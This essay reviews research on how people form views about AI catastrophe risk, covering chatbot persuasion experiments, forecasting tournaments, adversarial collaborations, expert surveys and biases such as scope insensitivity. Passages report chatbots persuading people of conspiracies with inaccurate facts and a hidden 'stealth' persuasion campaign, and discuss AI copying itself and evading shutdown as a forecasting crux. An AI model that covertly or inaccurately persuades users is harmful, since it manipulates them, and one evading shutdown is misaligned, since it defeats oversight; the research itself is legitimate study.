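Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand recruited 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory and asked them to explain why. Some then discussed the theory for about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model that the researchers had instructed to change their minds. A control group talked with the model about an unrelated subject. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the first group than in the control group. In a second study, the difference was 12.3 points. Even people who called the theory extremely important to them became less sure of it.

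Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found similar results for politics in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Conversations with two of the models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than 200-word messages written by the same models. The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Giving a model details about the person, including the reasons for their opinion, added less than half a point on average. A large supply of relevant facts may matter more than tailored replies, which Costello and colleagues had expected to be important.

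The facts a chatbot uses to persuade people need not be true. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), people who talked with a chatbot arguing for a conspiracy theory came to believe it more. They also trusted AI more afterwards than people whose chatbot had argued against one. Telling the model to use only accurate information made the increase in belief much smaller, and a corrective conversation reversed it. So if a chatbot persuaded thousands of people that AI is dangerous, or that it is safe, that would not show that the claim is true.

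*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that chatbots persuaded people less, though still to some extent, when they knew the aim was to persuade them. People who knew this also thought worse of the campaign and its sponsor.

In all these experiments, the researchers arranged the conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when they don't. The researchers built a chatbot for 3,160 American voters to use for ordinary tasks. For some users, it argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. After five weeks, only a third of these users had encountered any such argument. They then added economic news and topic suggestions to the platform, but 40% of these users still hadn't encountered one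 by the end of week eight.

The hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation, which a separate group had at the end, moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimated that the campaign changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, and the conversation changed it by 21. A campaign about AI risk would face the same obstacle, because even an argument that works well on people who read it will change few minds if most people never read it.

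None of these chatbots argued about the risk of an AI catastrophe. *DeliberationBench* (2026) comes closer, with a randomised experiment on policy proposals in which six of the twelve topics concerned how chatbots should interact with people. Its control group also talked with a chatbot, but about travel, because just using one might change what people think about AI. This precaution would matter even more in a test of arguments about AI risk, because a chatbot that argues well is evidence of how capable AI has become, whatever it argues for.

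### How long the change lasts

Among the tests on AI risk, only Alexander's went back to people later. The other experiments show how much the answer can vary:

| Study | What people read or discussed | Follow-up | Effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | Essay on AI risk | 1 month | About two-thirds |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Political issue, with a chatbot | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
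| Velez and colleagues | Social media, with a chatbot that praised it | 3 weeks | About 60% |
| Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy theory, with a chatbot that disputed it | 2 months | No detectable loss |

The figure for Alexander's essays is probably too high. Of the 3,627 people who took the first survey, 1,280 did not return, and people who had lost interest in AI risk may have been the most likely to drop out. If everyone who dropped out had gone back to their original view, only about 43% of the effect would have remained across the whole group. Costello and colleagues made the same pessimistic assumption about the 14% who dropped out of their first study and still found an effect of 12.7 points.

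Conspiracy beliefs may have stayed lower because the chatbot had refuted specific claims and nothing later made those claims look true again. Later experience is more likely to change opinions about AI risk, because someone who raises their estimate after reading an essay will keep using harmless chatbots and will also see news that could push the estimate either way.

### A trial that could settle it

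Most of these weaknesses are easy to fix. A decisive trial would recruit people who know little about AI risk, measure their familiarity with it beforehand, and randomly assign them to five groups. One group would read the case that AI could cause a catastrophe, another would read the case that it is unlikely to, and two would read both cases in opposite orders. The fifth would read an equally long text on another subject. If people ended up more worried only when the case for danger came last, the order would matter more than the arguments.

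Advocates on each side should write their own texts and agree in advance on how to analyse the results. A month later, a different organisation could ask the same people about AI among a dozen other subjects, so that few would connect the questions with what they had read. Alexander had the simpler idea of repeating the survey after a year. By then people might have forgotten which essay they had read, but the researcher could still identify their group from their birth date.

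If individual changes again have a standard deviation of 15 points, a study would need about 90 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise as large as the one at Harvard. Detecting a rise of 1.3 points would take about 2,100 per group. If only 40% of that rise remained after a month, detecting it would take about 13,000 per group, even if nobody dropped out. A study that large would be expensive but possible, since Hackenburg and colleagues recruited almost 77,000 people.

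The trial could also include a sixth group that received only a link to the case for danger and was not paid to read it. The researchers could then count how many people opened the link.

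## How experts and forecasters respond to arguments and evidence

Most of the people in those studies spent a few minutes on an argument, whereas specialists and skilled forecasters have spent months on the same arguments, with money at stake and opponents who answered back. They learned each other's arguments but still disagreed. This suggests that newcomers don't fail to settle on a view only because they lack time, skill or a good opponent.

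### Four months in a tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on particular threats or on existential risk in general. Hadshar, who summarised the AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, says the tournament had four stages and rewarded people for persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts. Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, which the institute later merged into mixed teams. Finally, each mixed team read another's reasoning.

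The institute could pay people for accuracy on questions that would be answered within a few years. It couldn't do this for questions about 2100, so it also rewarded people for correctly predicting what others would say. This gave them a reason to learn what the other side thought, but no reason to agree with it.

The median forecasts for 2100 were far apart:

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
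|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Anything kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Anything causes human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The AI rows show the views of AI experts, and the other rows show the views of all the experts. Experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters about every threat, but the gap was widest for AI. According to Karger and colleagues, four months of discussion did not substantially change either group's views.

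The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who follow Bayes' rule can't go on disagreeing if they share the same prior and have common knowledge of each other's estimates. Experts and superforecasters may well have started from different priors, in which case the theorem doesn't rule out their disagreement.

Karger and colleagues favour a less flattering explanation, that people look for evidence confirming their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Those forecasts could also come from a belief that the danger begins when AI surpasses humans, which would justify ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. But the same people also overestimated how high others' long-range forecasts of AI risk would be, which is harder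 to explain this way because it was a mistake about other people's opinions.

Some readers thought the tournament had not been a fair test. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the case for AI risk before, and that a couple of months of discussing it alongside a dozen other questions was not enough. One participant who was worried about AI admitted that they had mostly forgotten that some smart people thought recent advances were hype, and were unprepared to argue with them.

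### Eleven against eleven

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to answer these objections with a smaller and more intense project. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, eleven people sceptical about AI risk worked with eleven who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project.

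The sceptics read an introductory series on the importance of AI, and most of them attended sessions where they could question AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined this narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition excluded a future in which AI permanently ruled over billions of people.

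| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, but their mean fell, so it is unclear whether they became more worried. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, a change 250 times as large in percentage points. Under Bayes' rule, though, similarly weak evidence would produce either shift, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 for the sceptics' rise and 0.75 for the concerned group's fall. A sceptic at 0.10% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 333 to reach 25%.

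Even these small changes had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason.

At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that the disagreement did not come from misunderstanding. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary pointed out that the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out one concerned participant's argument that survival requires many things to go right. Three of the concerned participants said they were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group.

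Other adversarial collaborations don't usually end in agreement either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said someone had shifted their beliefs, 24% said no one had, and 41% said it was complicated.

Despite their different headline forecasts, the two groups agreed on some longer-term questions. Both thought AI would very probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. They also gave similar chances, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very bad. This similarity is partly due to the longer list of outcomes and partly to the longer period. When asked by what year AI would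 displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

### Scoring a crux

The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, meaning questions that would mostly have an answer by 2030 and that would change people's views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. With the project's staff, they came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. A question is a good crux for someone if they are unsure of the answer and learning it would change what they believe.

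Rosenberg and colleagues give an example. Someone thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, and a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, they would raise their estimate to 28%. If it doesn't, they would lower it to 15.7%. (The weighted average is still 20%, as coherence requires.) Multiplying the size of each change by its probability gives the change they should expect:

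0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3 ≈ 5.6 percentage points

The project's own score uses logarithms instead of percentage points, because going from 0.1% to 0.2% can matter more than going from 15% to 18%. It is based on entropy, which, like the *p*(1 − *p*) used earlier, is largest at 50% and zero at certainty:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

The value of a crux is a person's current entropy minus the entropy they expect to have, on average, once they know the answer. In the example, entropy falls from 0.500 to 0.490, so the crux removes about 2% of the person's uncertainty. Learning whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all of it. For the concerned group as a whole, 2% was close to the best score of any question about 2030.

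A second score measures how far an answer would bring two people together. The question that did best on this score was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. For a typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, the calculation goes like this:

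| Answer | Sceptic | Concerned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| No | 0.2% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The sceptic thought there was a 15% chance of a yes, and the concerned participant 31.5%, which combine to give 22.2%. The gap between them would be 30.3 points after a yes and 19.2 after a no, so the expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. Learning the answer would therefore close, on average, one point of a gap of nearly 23, or roughly 5% of the disagreement.

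A yes would push this pair further apart. The question brings them closer on average only because both expect a no, which would reassure the concerned participant. A yes would move the median sceptic from 0.1% to 1%, a stronger reaction than that of the sceptic in this pair, but the median sceptic gave a yes only a 1% chance.

A sceptic with coherent beliefs can't think any crux is likely to raise their estimate much. Someone at 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, or their current estimate would already be higher. Events before 2030 can also reveal only so much about the following seventy years. People may interpret the same answer differently, too. If AI resists being shut down, a worried person may imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic may imagine a technicality in a test. The project scored each question separately, so the combined effect of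 several surprises is unknown. If ten questions each closed 5% of the remaining gap, together they would close about 40% of the original gap, but the real questions overlap too much for that.

Many popular topics were not cruxes. The median person in each group would keep the same estimate of the risk of catastrophe whether or not US economic growth averaged 4% a year, AI wrote successful apps by itself, or the government required companies to test models before deployment.

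The best crux for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would learn most from seeing the median superforecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction by AI reach 5%. Concerned participants would learn most from seeing at least three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates of the chance of catastrophe. That would lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 6% and leave the median sceptic's unchanged. This could be simple conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people treat a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign that important new evidence has appeared.

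### Long chains of reasoning

The sceptics' favourite argument was that human extinction requires many things to go wrong in turn. AI must become extremely capable, develop harmful goals, escape control and then kill people in every remote corner of the world. If there are six such steps and each has an 80% chance, the chance of all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

The multiplication is correct only if each 80% is the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. People often estimate each step by itself, which can produce a large error when the steps share a cause. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that advanced AI is so hard to control that all six steps will happen, and a 40% chance that each step is an independent coin flip. Each step alone then has an 80% chance (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8), but the chance of all six is about 61%, more than twice the 26% we get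 by multiplying the six estimates.

A catastrophe could also happen in more than one way. Three independent routes, each with a 26% chance, would give a 60% chance of at least one. But whatever blocks one route, such as a reliable way of controlling AI, probably blocks the others as well. Such a shared cause makes it less likely that at least one route happens, although it makes it more likely that all the steps in a single route do. So a person who says that the steps are correlated should accept that the routes are too, and that the chance of at least one is therefore below 60%.

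The same arithmetic can support the opposite conclusion. If humanity survives only when six things all go right, and each has an 80% chance, the chance of survival is 26% and the chance of catastrophe is 74%. Whether it seems right to list the conditions for survival or the conditions for catastrophe depends on what a person thinks happens by default, and the two groups differed on this. Many sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the large mammals that disappeared from most continents after humans arrived.

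The number of steps also can't explain an estimate as low as 0.1%. If each step had an 80% chance, it would take 31 steps to produce an estimate that low. The sceptics gave the first of the six steps, very capable AI by 2100, a 90% chance, so the other five would have to average about 26%. The sceptics must therefore think that some of the steps are unlikely, and those steps are a better subject for debate than the number of steps.

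People worried about AI make such calculations too. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* describes a report in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied the chances of a series of steps and arrived at more than 10%. Reviewers put their own numbers into the same model and got different answers. Splitting the estimate into steps makes it easier to see where people disagree, though it doesn't resolve the disagreements.

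Sceptics also complained more generally that long theoretical arguments about the future are usually wrong. In the discussion under the institute's summary, one person replied that the worried side has to make such arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with history must explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the record. Another agreed but thought this didn't make the explanation more likely to be true. This commenter wrote that if smart people with good forecasting records aren't persuaded by an argument, that is a strong sign that it isn't good enough. A third asked whether the concerned participants trust long arguments on every subject or only on this one. Researchers could test this, and also check whether people who trust such arguments make worse forecasts.

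In public debate, optimists and pessimists about AI both use long arguments. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down Lex Fridman podcast guests' statements about AI into premises and conclusions. Pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.9 premises and optimistic ones on 5.5. About three-quarters of all conclusions depended on at least one premise the speaker never stated.

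On existential risk, the podcast guests differed mainly in their forecasts and causal beliefs, and much less in their values. The optimistic AI researcher Yann LeCun and the pessimistic computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treated human extinction as unacceptable and agreed about what AI could currently do. They disagreed about how fast it would improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and the reasons they give in an interview may not be the ones that convinced them. But if the finding is right, evidence should be able to settle more of this dispute than if it were about values.

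### When the evidence arrived

The sceptics in the collaboration said that real demonstrations of danger would change their views more than theory, and their forecasts support this. Sceptical and concerned participants both gave a 5% chance that, by 2030, there would be a theoretical solution to aligning AI with human intentions that was accepted by most people who had studied it carefully. Such a solution would lower the median concerned participant's risk estimate from 25% to 2% but leave the median sceptic's unchanged. A finding that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold.

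These were predictions about their own reactions. Much evidence about AI's abilities has appeared since then, and some of it surprised both experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checked the 38 questions that had answers by 2025. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across this and three other AI tests, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%.

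The experts' forecasts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters' did. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right about the pace of AI would now favour the experts by 79% to 21%. But experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and were less accurate there. Specialists may simply be too optimistic about their own field, in which case the experts did better on AI because it happened to advance quickly.

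Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and the typical member of neither group beat a simple rule that extended current trends. People who did well on these questions were no more or less worried about the long run than people who did badly. A correct forecast about a mathematics contest is weak evidence that someone is right about extinction, especially since both sides of the 2023 collaboration already expected very capable AI by 2100.

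Later forecasts of AI progress were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts were right or fairly close on four tests, but 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, which measures hacking skill.

A 2025 study of AI and epidemics by the Forecasting Research Institute came closer to testing how a demonstration affects estimates of risk. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%, but 1.5% if an AI model could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most thought this wouldn't happen until after 2030, but later testing showed that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. By the experts' own forecasts, this result should have raised their estimate of the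 risk about fivefold. Those forecasts can't show whether the experts changed their estimates that much when they heard the news.

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel does ask the same people again. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, its members estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports these averages:

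| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters started with lower estimates than experts and moved about twice as far. This is consistent with demonstrations persuading them, though the nine months of AI news also contained arguments. Most individuals moved little, and 11% of experts and superforecasters lowered their estimates by more than a level. Superforecasters had previously expected slower AI progress than experts, but by 2026 they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than experts did.

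Respondents can expect AI to matter more without expecting it to kill people. In the same survey, 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts thought that AI would be good for the United States overall. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the panel's next survey, which asked about catastrophe directly. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid.

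The tournament's AI experts gave an unconditional estimate of 12% in 2022. The new figures don't show that experts have become less worried, because the panel consists of different people who answered a different question. Readers also can't combine the two new estimates into one using the 23% that an earlier survey of the panel reported for rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* now makes clear that this number is the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to say in 2030 that rapid progress has happened, not the probability that it will happen.

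There is good evidence that forecasters have raised their expectations of what AI will do, but not that they have raised their estimates of catastrophe. They do expect smaller disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public. The survey closed on 10 June 2026, a month before the public learned of the attack on Hugging Face, so it can't measure how the attack affected anyone's estimates.

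### AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers show a similar split between expectations of progress and estimates of risk. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the forecast for when machines would have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in all three surveys. Many researchers could have changed their minds without moving the median, because 5% is a popular round number. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question.

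Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked whether sceptical researchers know the arguments they reject. Of the 111 AI experts who responded, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the term. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (the study of how to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

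Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and most of the safety researchers in the sample had been through the same fellowship programme as Field. Familiarity with instrumental convergence also correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that view. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration studied the arguments for a median of 80 hours and hardly changed their estimates, which makes them a strong counterexample to Field's suggestion.

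Field also randomly assigned each expert one of four short readings, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a control article that didn't mention existential risk. Experts became slightly more concerned, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the different readings had similar effects. Only 87 people got that far in the survey, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result is consistent with the Harvard talk, where no self-described expert became more worried.

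### Two famous changes of mind

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the early work behind modern AI, and both became publicly alarmed about it in 2023. Hinton left Google that May and told the *New York Times* that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years or more away. In other interviews he gave two reasons. One was that a Google model could explain why a joke was funny. The other was that many copies of a digital model can share what each learns almost at once, which human brains can't do.

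Bengio had known the arguments about AI risk for years and had read Russell's book on the subject, but he writes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023) that he did not take the danger to heart until after ChatGPT appeared. He adds that researchers find it hard to accept that work they believed was good for the world might be harmful.

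Both accounts support the sceptics' claim that demonstrations persuade people when theory does not. But the theory may still have mattered in Bengio's case, because it helped him understand what ChatGPT might mean. Someone who had never heard the arguments might have seen ChatGPT as just a useful program.

These cases are weak evidence about experts in general. Hinton and Bengio explained their reasons afterwards, and people can be wrong about what changed their minds. Journalists also had little reason to interview researchers whose views stayed the same after they tried ChatGPT. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, saw the same systems and still put the risk of catastrophe close to zero. Among thousands of researchers, a few would change their minds dramatically even if average opinion barely moved, and in the surveys by Grace and colleagues the median estimate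 of the chance of disaster did not change.

Researchers learn more when people write down beforehand what would change their minds, as the 22 participants in the collaboration did. Most of the participants' questions will have answers by the end of 2030, and researchers can then ask the sceptics whether they now put the risk at 1%.

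## How the number of lives at stake affects concern

The case for worrying about a catastrophe depends on how many people it would kill as well as how likely it is, though forecasters argue mainly about the likelihood. Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by its death toll. An event that is certain to kill a million people has an expected loss of a million deaths. So does a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a billion people, or a 1-in-8,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive.

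Under expected value theory, people should choose the action with the best average result, so these three prospects are equally bad. Some theories of rational choice instead give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and some precautionary principles put avoiding extinction ahead of everything else. Multiplying the number of lives at stake by the probability of losing them is still useful for measuring how far people's concern departs from a simple count of lives.

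### Paying for birds

In a survey from the early 1990s, shoppers at malls in the US state of Georgia said how much they would pay to stop migratory waterfowl from dying in ponds of waste oil. One group read that 2,000 birds a year were at stake, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively. Economists call this scope insensitivity, meaning that concern grows far less than in proportion to the number of lives at stake.

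Exxon sponsored the research after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when surveys like this could affect how much the company had to pay. The economist Richard Carson, who had worked for the state of Alaska on the same spill, argues in *Contingent Valuation Surveys* that people aren't generally insensitive to scope. The bird survey was also flawed because it described the deaths as much less than 1%, less than 1% or about 2% of all the waterfowl, and some shoppers may reasonably have thought that all three numbers were small.

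The usual test checks whether people pay significantly more to save more. Desvousges, who led the bird survey, later pointed out with Mathews and Train, in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation* (2012), that this doesn't show whether people pay enough more. They found only three studies that made it possible to judge this. How much would be enough is also unclear, because few people who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds could afford $8,000 to save 200,000.

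### When a life is one of many

Ratings and yes-or-no decisions avoid the problem of what people can afford. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, asked 162 students whether a small country should send a water-purification plane to various camps for Rwandan refugees. The plane would keep about 1,500 people alive each day wherever it went. Students chose to send it 93% of the time when the camp held 11,000 people, but only 59% of the time when it held 250,000. (These figures leave out students who wrongly thought the plane would save more people in a small camp.)

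The students marked down the large camps by about the same amount whether those camps already had 5% or 93% of the clean water they needed. This is evidence against two possible explanations: that the students feared a little clean water would start a riot in a large camp, or that they expected the people it saved to soon catch the disease again. Either concern should have made them most reluctant to send the plane to large camps that had almost no clean water.

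In another of the studies, 165 students imagined running a charity and said how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. About two-thirds required it to save more lives if the disease was deadlier. Their median answer was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Another 28% gave the same number for every disease, with a median of 100.

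Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues compare this to the way people perceive light. A candle makes an obvious difference in a dark room and hardly any in a bright one. Psychologists often describe such perceptions with a power law:

perceived size = *k* × (actual size)^β

The perceived size of a loss can be modeled as the number of deaths raised to a power, β. When β is 1, perceived size grows in proportion to the number of deaths, and when β is lower, it grows more slowly. One study of how people perceive deaths in wars estimated β at 0.32. With that exponent, a war that kills ten times as many people seems only about twice as large, since 10^0.32 is about 2.1.

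The opening example goes far beyond anything the study tested, but if the same exponent held, a billion deaths would seem only about nine times as bad as a million. Someone who then adjusted for the 1-in-1,000 chance would find the gamble less than 1% as bad as losing a million people for certain, although the expected loss is the same.

This numbness depends heavily on how people receive the information. In the war study, β rose to 0.99 when people saw the same casualties as deaths per day instead of deaths per war. The students also judged the treatments differently when they saw all three side by side, along with how many lives each would save. Only about 16% then ranked them by the share of patients saved.

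In *Music, pandas, and muggers*, Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004) explain differences in how much numbers affect concern by distinguishing valuation by calculation from valuation by feeling. People who calculate respond steadily as the number of victims rises, while people who go by feeling respond mostly to whether there is a victim at all. In one of their experiments, people offered more to save four pandas than one when dots represented the animals, but the number made little difference when they saw photographs. A campaign that uses one emotional photograph may therefore raise concern about a disaster while making people less sensitive to its size.

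The psychologist Christopher Olivola, writing for the British Academy, offers another explanation, which is that people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have come across. Most deadly events kill few people, so people know of many small tolls and very few large ones. If so, a medium-sized disaster should shock people more in a country unused to mass deaths.

Some psychologists make the stronger claim that compassion can fall as the number of victims rises. In *Psychic Numbing and Genocide*, Slovic (2006) starts from Mother Teresa's line "If I look at the mass I will never act" and uses this idea to ask why good people ignore mass murder. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* describes several kinds of evidence that compassion falls in this way. In a famous 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic, people gave more to one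 named girl in Mali than to millions of hungry people described only by statistics. But when Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated it with about 1,000 people in 2023, they found no such difference. There is better evidence that compassion levels off than that it falls.

People who judge by proportions should be enthusiastic about a project that is certain to prevent human extinction, because it would save everyone in danger. Real projects are more likely to reduce the risk slightly, for example from 5% to 4.9%, which sounds trivial even though it would save eight million lives in expectation.

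Some people also have a sensible reason not to worry more about a larger death toll. Your own chance of dying is the same whether a disaster has a 1% chance of killing everyone in your town or a 1% chance of killing everyone on Earth. Someone who worries mainly about themselves and their family has little reason to find the second much more frightening.

### Ignoring the odds

Feelings can also make people less sensitive to probability. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people what they would pay to avoid either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock. These were the median answers:

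| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Cass Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that when an outcome arouses strong emotions, people focus on how bad it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. Probability neglect differs from availability, which makes a vivid event seem more likely. A person can know that the chance is tiny and still be almost as frightened as if it were large.

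Sunstein tested the idea on 83 law students, who said what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. With a plain description of the cancer, students facing a risk of 1 in 100,000 offered only 173% more on average than those facing 1 in 1,000,000, though the risk was ten times as high. With a gruesome description, they offered 81% more. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant, so the experiment is suggestive at best.

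Emotion may not be the cause. *Valuing Money and Things* points out that it is easy to multiply $20 by 1% but hard to multiply an electric shock by anything. *A shocking experiment* (2007) had people choose between gambles with real shocks and found that they weighted the probabilities much as people do in gambles over money.

Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, found more support for Sunstein. Forty students put a price on avoiding each of 12 drug side effects, such as insomnia or memory loss. They then chose between risky drugs, and between money gambles in which each side effect was replaced by the student's own price for avoiding it. They picked the option with the better expected value 61% of the time in the money gambles and 49% in the drug choices. In a later study, the researchers recorded what people looked at before choosing, and found that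 they paid less attention to the probabilities when the outcomes were side effects. But side effects are more upsetting than money and harder to multiply by a probability, so these results don't rule out the rival explanation.

### Rounding down to zero

People can also treat a small chance as no chance at all. In an experiment that Sunstein cites, people bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss. When the chance of the loss was well above 1%, their average bids were close to the expected loss. At 1%, some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss, so an average would describe hardly anyone's bid. When the researchers raised the loss to $40, making the expected loss 40 cents, the same split lasted through 50 rounds.

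Treating a small risk as zero can save effort. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, suggest that people fail to insure against rare disasters because finding out the probability takes time and trouble, which may not be worthwhile if the chance is probably tiny.

Tiny chances add up over time. Sunstein describes a study in which 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt after learning that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip, or 1 in 4 million. Over 40,000 trips, the chance is about 1%. Similarly, a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe is easy to dismiss but comes to almost 10% over a century. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* suggests that telling people the total chance over a longer period could lead more of them to protect themselves, though it leaves open how long the effect lasts.

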